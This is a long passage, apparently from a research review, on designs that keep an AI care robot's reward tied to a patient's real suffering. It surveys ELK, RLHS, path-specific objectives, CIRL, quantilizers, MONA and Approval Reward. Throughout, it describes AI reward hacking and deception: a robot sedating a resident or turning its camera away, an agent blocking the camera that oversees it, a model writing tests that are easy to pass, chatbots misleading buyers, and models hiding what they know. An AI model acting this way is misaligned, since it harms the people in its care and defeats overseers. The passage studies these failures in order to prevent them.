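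What informed people want can also differ from what is good for them. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what we could reasonably want ourselves to desire, if fully informed, doesn't match our intuitions about well-being. For instance, a fully informed resident might still prefer to put up with pain rather than spend money she hopes to leave to her grandchildren. A system that followed her informed preference would respect her wishes without reducing her suffering.

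### Extrapolating from bleach to water

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. Muehlhauser and Helm quote him describing it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. The machine would act on these wishes where they agree.

In a comment under the LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky explains the basic step with the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. A machine that predicts her accurately will predict that she drinks it. If the machine can separate her values from her beliefs, it can replace her beliefs with its own better ones and predict what she would do then, which is choose water.

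Muehlhauser and Helm prefer satisfying the desires people would have if they were informed to satisfying their actual desires, because a powerful machine might satisfy actual desires by rewiring people to want something easier. Extrapolating from the desires people had before the machine influenced them would avoid that problem, but they admit that nobody knows which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include or how far those values would converge.

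*On the limits of idealized values* discusses several rival ways of idealizing a person and the choice between them. The essay notes that idealizing fits ordinary reflection, in which people ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't blinded by emotion. These questions can have different answers. Knowing more about an injury might make someone angrier about it, while removing the anger might leave her willing to put up with it.

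Separating values from beliefs is also difficult. A woman who drinks bleach may think it is water, or she may want to harm herself, and her behaviour fits both explanations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites results showing that a program can't in general learn both what people prefer and how they are biased from their behaviour alone, so its designers have to assume something about how people make mistakes.

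### When a means looks like an end

People's choices can be similarly ambiguous about what they want for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Something wanted for itself, such as health, is a terminal goal, and something wanted only as a way to get it is an instrumental goal.

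Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices mix the two, because people judge an unfinished sequence of events partly by what they expect to follow. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also holds that people mentally extend partial outcomes towards likely futures. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, but the learning program assumes they care only about what each step contains, then given enough comparisons, the learned reward for a state will equal its long-term value plus a constant. The program will therefore reward the system for reaching a state where success is likely to follow, before it has succeeded.

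They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for one minute, and then for longer periods. If the therapist earns reward for the one-minute exercise, it may repeat that exercise forever, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop.

Their mathematical example shows how a small error in the learned reward can lead a system to stop curing patients. In a version with invented numbers, a cure is worth 100 points, the unpleasant exercise before it is worth −1, and 98 uneventful days separate each cure from the next exercise. Curing patients earns 99 points every 100 days, or about 1 a day. Suppose the learned reward gives the exercise 5 points instead of −1. Curing patients then scores 105 points every 100 days, while repeating the exercise daily scores 500. The system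 therefore repeats the exercise, which loses 1 point a day by the true values.

The failure occurs only when the real goal is hard to reach again and the system can repeat the step before it. Marklund and colleagues prove the failure for this simple example and leave a general theorem to later work, but any learned model of an adviser's wishes could have the same flaw. If the resident's adviser approves of a pain assessment only because it leads to treatment, a robot that mistook the assessment for the goal would keep repeating the assessment.

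### Ratings after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take a more practical approach to informed preference. Before an evaluator rates the system, they show her what would probably happen next. This gives her better information without trying to change her values.

Most of the experiments concern shopping. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. After they talk, the customer buys one product or nothing. A separate language model then simulates the outcome, such as the customer finding out whether the new television has the 8K resolution they needed. The evaluator, also a language model during training, chooses the better of two conversations only after this simulation.

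In the usual method, the evaluator relies on a belief $b$ about the world that the chatbot has just influenced. In the new method, the outcome comes from a simulator $P$ that never sees the conversation. If $U$ is how well things go for the customer, the two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

A chatbot that calls an ordinary television 8K raises the foresight value but not the hindsight value. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words can't affect the simulator's errors.

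Real utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67. After Llama-2-7B, a small language model, was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers rated it 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but real utility was −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. When the assistant's own weaker model simulated the outcomes, utility was still 0.12.

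Liang and colleagues then tested a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people, who rated the chatbot after their decision and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
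| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence that users can be satisfied at first even when the outcome is bad, and that information about the outcome can reveal the problem.

But the shopping task is unusually easy to simulate, because the experimenters told participants what they needed and a computer could look up whether a product had it. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't show that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned a similar tactic with bookings.

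The simulation must also run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that ignoring consequences after $N$ steps can change the comparison by at most $\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 10% less than the last, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This limit doesn't cover errors within the simulation, such as wrongly predicting that a sedated resident feels no pain.

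### Preferences that the system can change

An adviser starts from a particular person, but a system that lives with someone for years can change that person. Carroll and colleagues model this by giving a person a separate reward function for each possible state of mind. In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. In this state, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even on days when she is tired. If the trainer leaves her alone, she returns to her original state of mind.

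The example has only an earlier and a later self. To add a reflective self, suppose that Diana, after careful thought, values the first nudge at 20, each further nudge at −5 because she dislikes nagging, and being left alone at 0. The table shows the totals over three days.

| Who judges | Never nudge | Nudge once | Nudge daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, tired Diana | 30 | −80 | −300 |
| Later, energised Diana | −300 | −100 | 300 |
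| Reflective Diana (invented) | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Whoever she is at the time | 30 | −190 | 100 |

The three selves each choose a different policy. A system that adds up Diana's satisfaction as she feels it each day, as many recommendation systems in effect do, nudges her every day. The first day is bad, but the nudging makes her easier to please afterwards, so her total satisfaction is higher.

Whether that is wrong depends on the story behind the numbers. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Like Diana, Bob objects beforehand and approves afterwards, but most people would side with the earlier Bob, whereas they might side with the later Diana. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which self is right.

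Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. If the system goes by initial preferences and Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses it, it will keep him that way. Going by final preferences lets the system change people without restriction. The most cautious option allows only policies that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction, and for both Bob and Diana this leaves only inaction. Coherent extrapolated volition is one way of privileging a single set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues don't object to that if the choice is right, but somebody has to make it, and the ideal state of mind may be one that no real person can reach.

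Satisfying even the right preferences can lead to a bad result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that helps him achieve this ambition turns him into a poet who hates being one. An adviser who understood this might tell him to write anyway, or to take up something else.

### Gaming the imagined adviser

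All these designs replace the person's informed preference with a model of it, so the system's reward depends on the model's output. The following table lists hypothetical ways a care robot could get a more favorable output without helping the resident.

| What the robot influences | Example |
|---|---|
| Her starting preferences | Neglect her until she no longer wants help |
| The idealization | Use an adviser so calm that pain hardly bothers her |
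| The information | Give the adviser the risks of surgery but not the effects of leaving a fracture untreated |
| The simulated consequences | Predict that the sedative will relieve the pain |

None of this has to be planned. If engineers train the adviser model and the robot together on the same reward, training will reinforce any change that makes the adviser's standards easier to meet.

An honest mistake in the simulator is enough to produce the last row. Suppose the simulator assigns probability $q$ to the sedative relieving the resident's pain as quickly as it quiets her. The expected cost of the sedative is $130q + 480(1-q)$, which is lower than the nurse's 200 when $q$ is above 0.8. An accurate simulator would give a much lower $q$. But a simulator that learned from care records, in which sedated residents have low pain scores, could easily put $q$ at 0.9. It would have learned about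 suffering from the same outward signs as the face reader, and its adviser would then approve of the sedative, believing she was fully informed.

An informed-preference model is better than a face reader at stopping tricks that change what an observer sees, such as a mask, because it can account for tricks it knows about. A good simulator would use the robot's own records of giving a drug or turning its camera. Training the simulator separately, for accuracy alone, and then freezing it would help, but the robot could still search for actions that the frozen model misjudges. The model also remains a proxy, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee against gaming it.

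The model's mistakes are harder to catch than a face reader's. A nurse can look at a resident and see that the software missed a grimace, but she can't check what the resident's adviser would have said. The robot can also defend almost anything by claiming that the resident would agree if she understood. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to speak for someone's "real" self can feel entitled to ignore or coerce the actual person.

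The proposal is probably an improvement if the robot can't influence the adviser and the consequences are easy to check, as with the television. If the robot controls the simulation, or if the outcome is somebody's private pain, the proposal may be no safer than the face reader and much harder to audit. The resident should therefore still be able to stop the robot by objecting, even when her imagined adviser approves.

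### Infants, animals and people with dementia

Some beings have no considered preferences, even uninformed ones. A newborn whose heel is pricked for a blood test has no views about the test. Designers could use the preferences she will have as an adult, but those depend partly on her upbringing, so a system that helped to raise her could influence the preferences by which it is judged.

It is harder to work out what an animal would want if it were informed. A rabbit that understood surgery, probability and its own future would no longer be much like a rabbit, and it might find ordinary rabbit life unbearable, as Sobel's adviser might find ordinary human life. Researchers can test simpler preferences. When chickens can choose between feed with and without a painkiller, lame chickens eat more of the painkiller feed than healthy ones do. Such a test shows what an animal prefers after trying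 both feeds, but it can't show what the animal would think about a painful treatment that would help it a month later.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall suggests that a person's good is what someone who cares about her should want for her sake. This works for infants and animals because the carer does the reasoning. But it loses the appeal of informed preferences, which is that the being's own values determine what is good for it. The carer must decide what is good for a rabbit, presumably from some view about pain, health and freedom to move, and still judge its pain from outward signs.

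The nursing-home resident falls in between. She once had considered views about her life, and she may now have different wishes that she can't explain. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked how doctors should treat Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy, if she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. Dworkin thought her earlier wishes should prevail, while the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gave priority to the interests of the woman she had become. On either view, the resident should get pain relief for her broken hip. But the two views could lead to different decisions about an operation that would keep her alive for another ten years, and more facts wouldn't settle whether her adviser should speak for her earlier self or her present one.

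## Designs meant to keep the signal tied to suffering

Whichever self her adviser speaks for, the resident needs a robot that can tell her hip hurts and has a reason to do something about it. Researchers have proposed several designs that might provide that ability, that reason, or both. Some change what the machine is rewarded for, some limit how hard it pursues the reward, and others add a motive or change how it represents people. Most were meant to solve other problems, such as machines that mislead their users, and nobody seems to have tried them on a patient's pain, so the examples with the resident are extrapolations.

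### Rewarding what the machine believes

A robot that turns its camera to the wall has enough information to infer that the image is misleading. If its reward depended on its beliefs about the resident instead of on the camera image, turning the camera away should not increase that reward.

Suppose the robot gives even odds to her suffering at level 8 and to her being comfortable at 0, so its expected score for her is 4. If it looks, it will find either 8 or 0, which also average 4. A robot with well-calibrated beliefs therefore can't expect to lower the score by avoiding evidence. It also has a reason to look, which is to find out whether to call the nurse.

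The hard part is finding out what the model believes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine training a model to predict what cameras will show, then searching for plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is happening. The model may well represent the tampering, since that would help it predict the pictures, but a person looking at the pictures can't see it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

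One could train a reporter, a component that answers questions about a situation, by rewarding answers that people judge correct. But two quite different reporters would do well. A "direct translator" answers from the model's own representation of the situation, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the same pictures. ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with a diamond that is either safe or stolen by a thief who hacked the camera. The pictures are identical in both cases, so the human simulator gives the same answer. If asked about a sedated resident, it would say that she looks comfortable.

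Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem in mathematical form. They call an answer $y$ honest if the machine considers it at least as probable as any alternative $\hat y$, given what it has observed:

$$\Pr_{A}(Y=y \mid o) \ \ge\ \Pr_{A}(Y=\hat y \mid o).$$

An answer is truthful if it is correct. Honest and truthful answers provably coincide for a machine that is capable enough and has enough information, which suggests training honesty by rewarding correct answers.

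An invented example shows why that may not work. Evaluators label 100 residents as in pain or comfortable. Five of the residents laugh when they hurt, and the evaluators wrongly label them as comfortable. A machine that labels every resident correctly agrees with 95 of the evaluators' labels, while a machine that simulates the evaluators agrees with all 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluators make mistakes that a machine can learn, every machine that performs optimally in training is a simulator. If somebody corrects the five labels, both machines score 100, so the scores no longer distinguish them. Their main theorem shows that in this case, if the evaluators would still make mistakes somewhere outside training, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable machine over another may produce the simulator.

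Training may still produce honest reporting, because real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well, though nobody has shown that they favour this one. The theorem also applies to training that depends only on a machine's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the machine's internals. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier by assuming that the machine and its developers divide the world into the same variables. That assumption is reasonable for a diamond, but a machine's model might contain nothing that corresponds to how bad the resident feels, and then there would be no belief to elicit.

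Researchers have had some success inspecting a network's internal activity, often with a simple classifier called a probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from language models whose written answers were wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use the fact that a user was female but deny having that information. Their most effective techniques were to write the first words of a reply and let the model finish it, which often revealed the secret. Techniques that inspected the network also helped, but less.

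Probes do worse on sycophantic lies, the kind a care robot would be most likely to learn, such as telling a family what they hope to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but performed poorly on sycophantic lies and on conversations where the user expected falsehoods. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes did not consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game. *Did you lie?* (2026) instead asks the model whether it has just lied and reads its internal activity as it answers yes or no. The median accuracy across the models tested was 0.82 on one set of deceptions, where guessing would give 0.5.

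A detector that good could help an inspector decide which robots to examine. Using it as a reward would be much less safe, because training could alter the activity that the probe measures, just as Google's misplaced penalty altered what a model wrote in its reasoning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes an alternative in which engineers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, from poor to excellent, and once it is deployed ask it to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. That depends on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator it never encountered in training. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of what networks do, which its executive director calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

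Even a perfect method would only reveal what the robot believes, even if that belief is wrong. If the robot learned about pain from the faces of sedated patients who were recorded as "comfortable", it would believe, and report, that the resident was fine.

### Cutting the path through the signal

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022 to leave the signal as it is and remove the machine's incentive to influence it. In the notation used for the mask, an action can change what the robot observes in two ways:

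```
            +--> s  (her suffering) ---------+
            |                                |
action a ---+                                +--> observation --> estimate --> reward
            |                                |
            +--> m  (drug, mask, camera) ----+
```

The upper path is the one the designers want the robot to use. The lower path contains what Farquhar and his colleagues call a delicate part of the state, something that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A path-specific objective gives the robot credit only for effects that don't pass through it. To score an action $a$, the designers calculate what the robot would have observed if $a$ had changed her suffering but left $m$ as it would have been under some harmless default action $a_0$:

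$$R\big(O(s(a),\,m(a_0))\big).$$

In the earlier example, the robot lost 200 points over the hour if it called the nurse, 130 if it gave the sedative and none if it turned its camera away. With $m$ held at its default, the calculation uses the face the patient would have shown without the drug and the picture the camera would have taken if it had not been turned. Her pain stays at 8 for the whole hour whether the robot gives the sedative or turns the camera, so it now loses 480 points for either one. It still loses 200 for calling the nurse, which is now the best choice.

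Calculating those numbers requires knowing how each action affects $s$ and $m$ separately. This is easy for a mask. But morphine both relieves pain and makes people drowsy, and both effects change her face. To separate them, the robot needs to know how much pain the morphine relieved, which is what it was trying to find out. If its causal model includes pain relief among the sedative's effects, the objective will favour the sedative.

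The method also makes the robot indifferent to manipulation rather than averse to it. If two treatments relieve her pain equally well but one leaves her too drowsy to complain about anything else, this objective gives the robot no reason to prefer the other.

Designers must also decide which variables to protect. For Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, they could protect her state of mind. The trainer would then judge daily nudges by the preferences she has on the couch, score them at −300, and leave her alone. Protecting Bob's state of mind would likewise keep him from becoming a conspiracy theorist. But a robot that relieves suffering has to be allowed to change how people feel, so its designers can't cut the path through $s$. The robot would therefore get full credit for secretly drugging somebody into real contentment, which uses the same path.

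### Treating distress as evidence

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues described a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot has to infer it from what she does. A grimace is a clue to what she wants, instead of a penalty in itself. Hiding the grimace doesn't change what she wants, and the robot loses information it could have used.

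This gives the robot a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it is considering a treatment that has a 70% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 points of harm. Going ahead is worth $7 - 6 = 1$ on average. If it proposes the treatment first and stops when she objects, the value is

$$7(1-f) - 6(1-d),$$

where $d$ is the chance that she objects to a harmful treatment and $f$ the chance that she objects to a helpful one.

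| Person | $d$ | $f$ | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects to harm, never to help | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Never responds | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resists nearly everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Asking is much better than going ahead when the person can judge the treatment and say no, but it makes no difference when the person never responds. If the robot models a resident as resisting nearly everything, its best choice is to ignore her resistance. Sometimes that would be correct, since people with dementia do fight off treatment that would help them. But the 102-year-old who fought the staff changing her incontinence brief stopped as soon as a nurse explained what was happening. A robot that attributed her resistance to dementia would have overruled a reasonable objection, even though its goal was to do what she wanted.

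The design depends on a correct model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Behaviour alone can't supply that model, as the example of the woman who drinks bleach shows. Carey showed in 2018 that errors in the robot's assumptions about the possible goals can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. If the true goal isn't among those the robot considers, more evidence may only make it more confident in a wrong one.

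The game also starts with a particular person whose goals count. The robot gains nothing by excluding her once the game has begun, but the game doesn't determine whether a newborn, a rabbit or the resident in the next room should be included.

### Optimising less

If the danger comes from searching too hard for the highest-scoring action, designers could limit the search. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this in 2016, called the quantilizer. It takes actions from a trusted source, such as a record of what good nurses do, ranks them by the proxy reward, and picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$.

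With $q$ at one tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the nurses. If $P_0$ is their distribution of actions, $P_q$ the quantilizer's, and $c(a)$ any harm that is zero or greater, then

$$P_q(a) \le \frac{P_0(a)}{q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{P_q}[c] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[c]}{q}.$$

The guarantee holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. If the nurses wrongly sedate someone in one decision out of 1,000, the quantilizer does so in at most one out of 100. That may still be a lot for a robot that makes 100 such decisions a day. The guarantee also depends on how well the nurses act. In a home where medication is always the first approach, sedation might account for 30% of the decisions about distressed residents. If sedation also scores best, it fills the top tenth, and the quantilizer sedates every time.

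Companies that train chatbots on human preferences commonly use a softer restraint, a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ multiplied by a measure of how far the new policy $\pi$ differs from the trusted policy $\pi_0$. With the usual measure, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

In the nursing home, the sedative scores 70 points better than the nurse. Suppose those are the only options and the trusted policy sedates one time in 1,000. With $\beta$ at 20, the robot sedates about 3% of the time. This rises to 52% with $\beta$ at 10 and nearly 100% with $\beta$ at 5. Unlike the quantilizer, this design has no cap on how often the robot sedates that holds regardless of the proxy's scores, so a large enough error in the reward can overcome any fixed penalty.

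Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan have argued for comparing the situations the two policies lead to instead of the actions they choose. Turning a camera is a single unusual action, but it leads to an hour of unusual pictures, so their measure would register it more strongly than a comparison of actions would.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits how far ahead the machine optimises. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only with the reward in the same step, plus a score from an overseer who judges whether the action looks sensible given its likely future effects. The machine relies on the overseer's foresight and never learns from how its plans turn out later.

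In one experiment, an agent earned points for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was meant to stop it after the first box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with a box and push in more. With MONA it didn't learn this, because blocking the camera earned no immediate points and the overseer had no reason to approve of it. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented that too.

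The nursing home shows what this does and doesn't fix. The approval scores below are invented, and each step lasts a minute.

| What the robot does | Ordinary reward over the hour | Reward in the first minute | Approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the nurse | −200 | −8 | 10 | 2 |
| Gives the sedative | −130 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Turns the camera away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sedative takes ten minutes to quiet her, so it loses its advantage under MONA. Turning the camera away brings a reward within the minute, and MONA alone doesn't prevent that. Here the overseer's approval of calling the nurse is just large enough to outweigh that reward. If the approval were 5 instead of 10, turning the camera away would score higher. An overseer who thought like the director of nursing who called medication "fastest and easiest" would approve of the sedative too.

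MONA also makes the machine less capable, since it can't learn a long-term plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. Byrnes notes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that Silver and Sutton want machines to find effective strategies that people don't understand, while their colleagues who developed MONA treat such strategies as a danger. He thinks both are right, and that MONA is too limiting for the most capable systems. This matters less in a nursing home, where a robot would be quite useful even if it did only what a good nurse could see the point of.

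### A second drive

On Byrnes's account, the sympathy described in *Social drives 1* makes a friend's misery unpleasant to us, so it gives us some reason to slip a magical antidepressant, if one existed, into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that such a drive by itself would lead a superintelligence to "bliss-maxxing", perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips.

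Byrnes thinks a second drive, Approval Reward, usually stops us. *Social drives 2* describes it as pleasure when people we like or admire seem to feel good about us, and displeasure when they seem to feel bad about us. As with sympathy, imagining the situation is enough to trigger it. Someone who considers drugging a friend imagines how the friend would react, feels a little of the shame in advance, and drops the idea. Byrnes suspects that people imagine thousands of times a day how they look to others, and come to take pride in being honest or helpful even when nobody is watching.

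Approval Reward differs from a reward for good behaviour in its timing, because it responds to thoughts and plans, including plans nobody would ever discover. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes imagines pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He expects this to produce a robot that wants him to notice it following the rules. To give a machine Approval Reward, engineers would have to build a reward based on the machine's plans, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that.

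Approval is easy to game. People flatter, sugar-coat bad news, pretend not to notice problems, and, if they are powerful, surround themselves with yes-men. The five ways of switching off sympathy also work on disapproval, so someone whose friends dislike what he does can stop paying attention to them or find new friends.

How useful Approval Reward is also depends on whose approval counts and what those people value. Byrnes says the drive responds most strongly to friends and to people we look up to. A care robot built on the same lines might care more about the doctor's opinion than the resident's, and a newborn has no opinion of the robot. If Byrnes is right, nearly all the staff of the American nursing homes had this drive, but it did not reliably stop them from drugging people who wanted a call light answered. Approval Reward pulls people towards the norms of those around them, so where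 colleagues valued quiet nights, it may even have encouraged the drugging.

The problem could be worse with a very powerful machine. In his later notes, Byrnes presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. He also says that shame works because being caught seems possible, and a clever enough machine could make being caught practically impossible. The optimist answers that pride doesn't need a real audience, since some people want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character without trying to brainwash the character. The pessimist replies that people with unchecked power often start to behave badly, so pride may need occasional contact with somebody who can object.

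After going back and forth on this for a long time, Byrnes now leans towards a machine that takes pride in finding out the truth and saying it, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". That might be better for the resident, because such a robot would want to know why she had gone quiet, but it would still need a reason to care about the answer.

### Making others resemble the self

Self-other overlap training, which reduced lying in several language models, shrinks the measured difference between a network's activity when it represents itself and when it represents someone else. A robot trained this way has no distress score to lower, but its network could still game the training by shrinking the difference where researchers measure it and keeping the distinction elsewhere. This is a less direct danger to the resident than a reward for making her look calm.

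The stronger objection is that overlap can extend the robot's concern to her only if it has suitable concern for itself. A robot could represent her pain exactly as it represents its own and be indifferent to both. If it does have preferences about itself, they may be the wrong ones to extend to her. A robot that treats being switched to standby as harmless might conclude that sedating her is harmless too.

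Carauleanu and colleagues could reply that they set out to reduce deception, and a robot that doesn't lie to the nurse about the resident is worth having. Rewarding the robot when the resident improves would give it the missing motive to help her, but the reward would again depend on an estimate of how she feels, which the robot could raise without making her feel better.

### The designs against the five links

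The table shows how each design handles one way of gaming each link. The example for suffering itself is the robot giving her a drug that makes her blissful without her consent, which changes how she really feels but in a way she would reject.

| Design | Suffering: bliss drug | Expression: sedative | Observation: camera turned away | Estimate: altered state model | Scope: resident no longer counted |
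|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the machine's honest beliefs | Not prevented | Prevented if it knows the drug only hides pain | Prevented if its beliefs are well calibrated | Prevented only if reports stay honest under training | Not prevented |
| Path-specific objective | Not prevented | Prevented if its causal model is right | Prevented if its causal model is right | Prevented if designers protect the state model | Prevented if designers protect the list |
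| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Prevented if it learns that she would refuse | Prevented if its model of people is right | Usually prevented, since it loses evidence | Prevented if it knows the change is uninformative | Depends on who is in the game |
| Quantilizer | Rare if trusted carers rarely do it | Rare if trusted carers rarely do it | Rare if trusted carers rarely look away | Rare, since carers don't edit software | Rare if trusted carers rarely do it |
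| MONA | Prevented if the overseer objects | Prevented unless the overseer approves | Prevented if approval outweighs the instant gain | Prevented if approval outweighs the instant gain | Prevented if approval outweighs the instant gain |
| Approval Reward | Discouraged if people it admires would object | Discouraged if people it admires would object | Discouraged if people it admires would object | Discouraged if people it admires would object | Depends on whose approval counts |
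| Self-other overlap | No incentive | No incentive | No incentive | No incentive | No incentive |

Overlap training, in the last row, looks best only because it gives the robot no reason to reduce either visible distress or suffering. In the other rows, most of the conditions concern the people around the robot: what the overseer approves of, how trusted carers behave, or whether the designers understood what a drug does. Scope is the least protected, because these designs mostly assume that somebody has already decided whose suffering counts.

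### Whether felt empathy would help

Everything so far has concerned functional empathy, which needs no feelings. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and his colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* that relying on it is a mistake. They think machines that model people's emotions without sharing them risk behaving like sociopaths, who may understand others well and use that understanding against them. They propose a vulnerable machine, with a body it must keep within safe limits and something like feelings about how well it is doing so. It would learn to extend those feelings to others. The hungry agents that Kingson Man, a co-author, later built with Yoshida are a very simple version of this idea.

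The argument makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that feeling gives better access to suffering. The hungry agents offer some support, since the Possessor learned to read its Partner's expression by first learning to read its own. But the Possessor's energy level was just a number, and there is no reason to think it felt hungry. It learned from its own expression because its body was similar to its Partner's. A robot with motors and a battery would not have a body similar to the resident's, even if it felt something.

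People's own feelings can also mislead them about others. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult says he doesn't care but watches anyway, and the boy happily thanks him, convinced that he has shared something wonderful. A machine with feelings might make the same kind of error more confidently than one that had only learned from data.

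The other claim is that feeling provides a motive that changing the outward sign alone can't satisfy. Christov-Moore and his colleagues are right that understanding isn't enough. Byrnes makes the same point with hunters and soldiers, who understand what their targets want and use that to kill them. But shared feeling doesn't necessarily supply what is missing. Humans have feelings and still look away, as most of Batson's students with low empathy did when leaving was easy.

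Stronger feelings might make this worse. In a reply to a reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares another person's distress to litter in a park. Someone bothered by one piece may pick it up, but if there is a dumpster's worth, they will sit somewhere else. Similarly, a robot that felt every resident's pain intensely would have a strong reason to stay away from the residents.

The best evidence for Christov-Moore's side is that most of Batson's high-empathy students helped even when they could leave. If Batson is right, they helped because they wanted Elaine's pain to end, and it is an open question whether a being has to feel anything to want that. A machine that acted on honest beliefs about her pain would also have no reason to leave. Feeling may be how evolution produced this motive in people, but it may not be the only way to produce it.

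A vulnerable machine would have needs that could compete with the resident's, as the Possessor's hunger competed with its Partner's. If it really could suffer, its makers would also have created another being whose suffering others can't observe directly, and its owners might find it convenient to train it not to complain.

### Proxies and pressure

The conclusion that every one of these designs uses a proxy is easy to confuse with the conclusion that every one fails once a capable machine has had enough training to find the proxy's weaknesses.

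Any design that responds to suffering has to rely on a stand-in for it, because nobody can observe another being's suffering directly. The stand-in may be a belief, a causal model, an objection, an overseer's opinion or an imagined look of disapproval. Felt empathy relies on one too, because the feeling responds to how the other person seems.

The second claim doesn't follow, and the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that simplified rewards are nearly always hackable, but not that machines will hack them. Friedl and colleagues proved that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, but their proof doesn't establish how often such training produces honesty anyway. In experiments, MONA prevented tricks that models learned under ordinary training. Showing evaluators the simulated consequences of a purchase made a chatbot more useful,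 even though the simulation was also a proxy.

Researchers knew that these designs had worked because they could check the truth independently, by counting the boxes in the hole, running the code, and looking up whether the television had 8K resolution. But nobody has shown comparable success for a being who can't report pain, where a failure could look exactly like a success.

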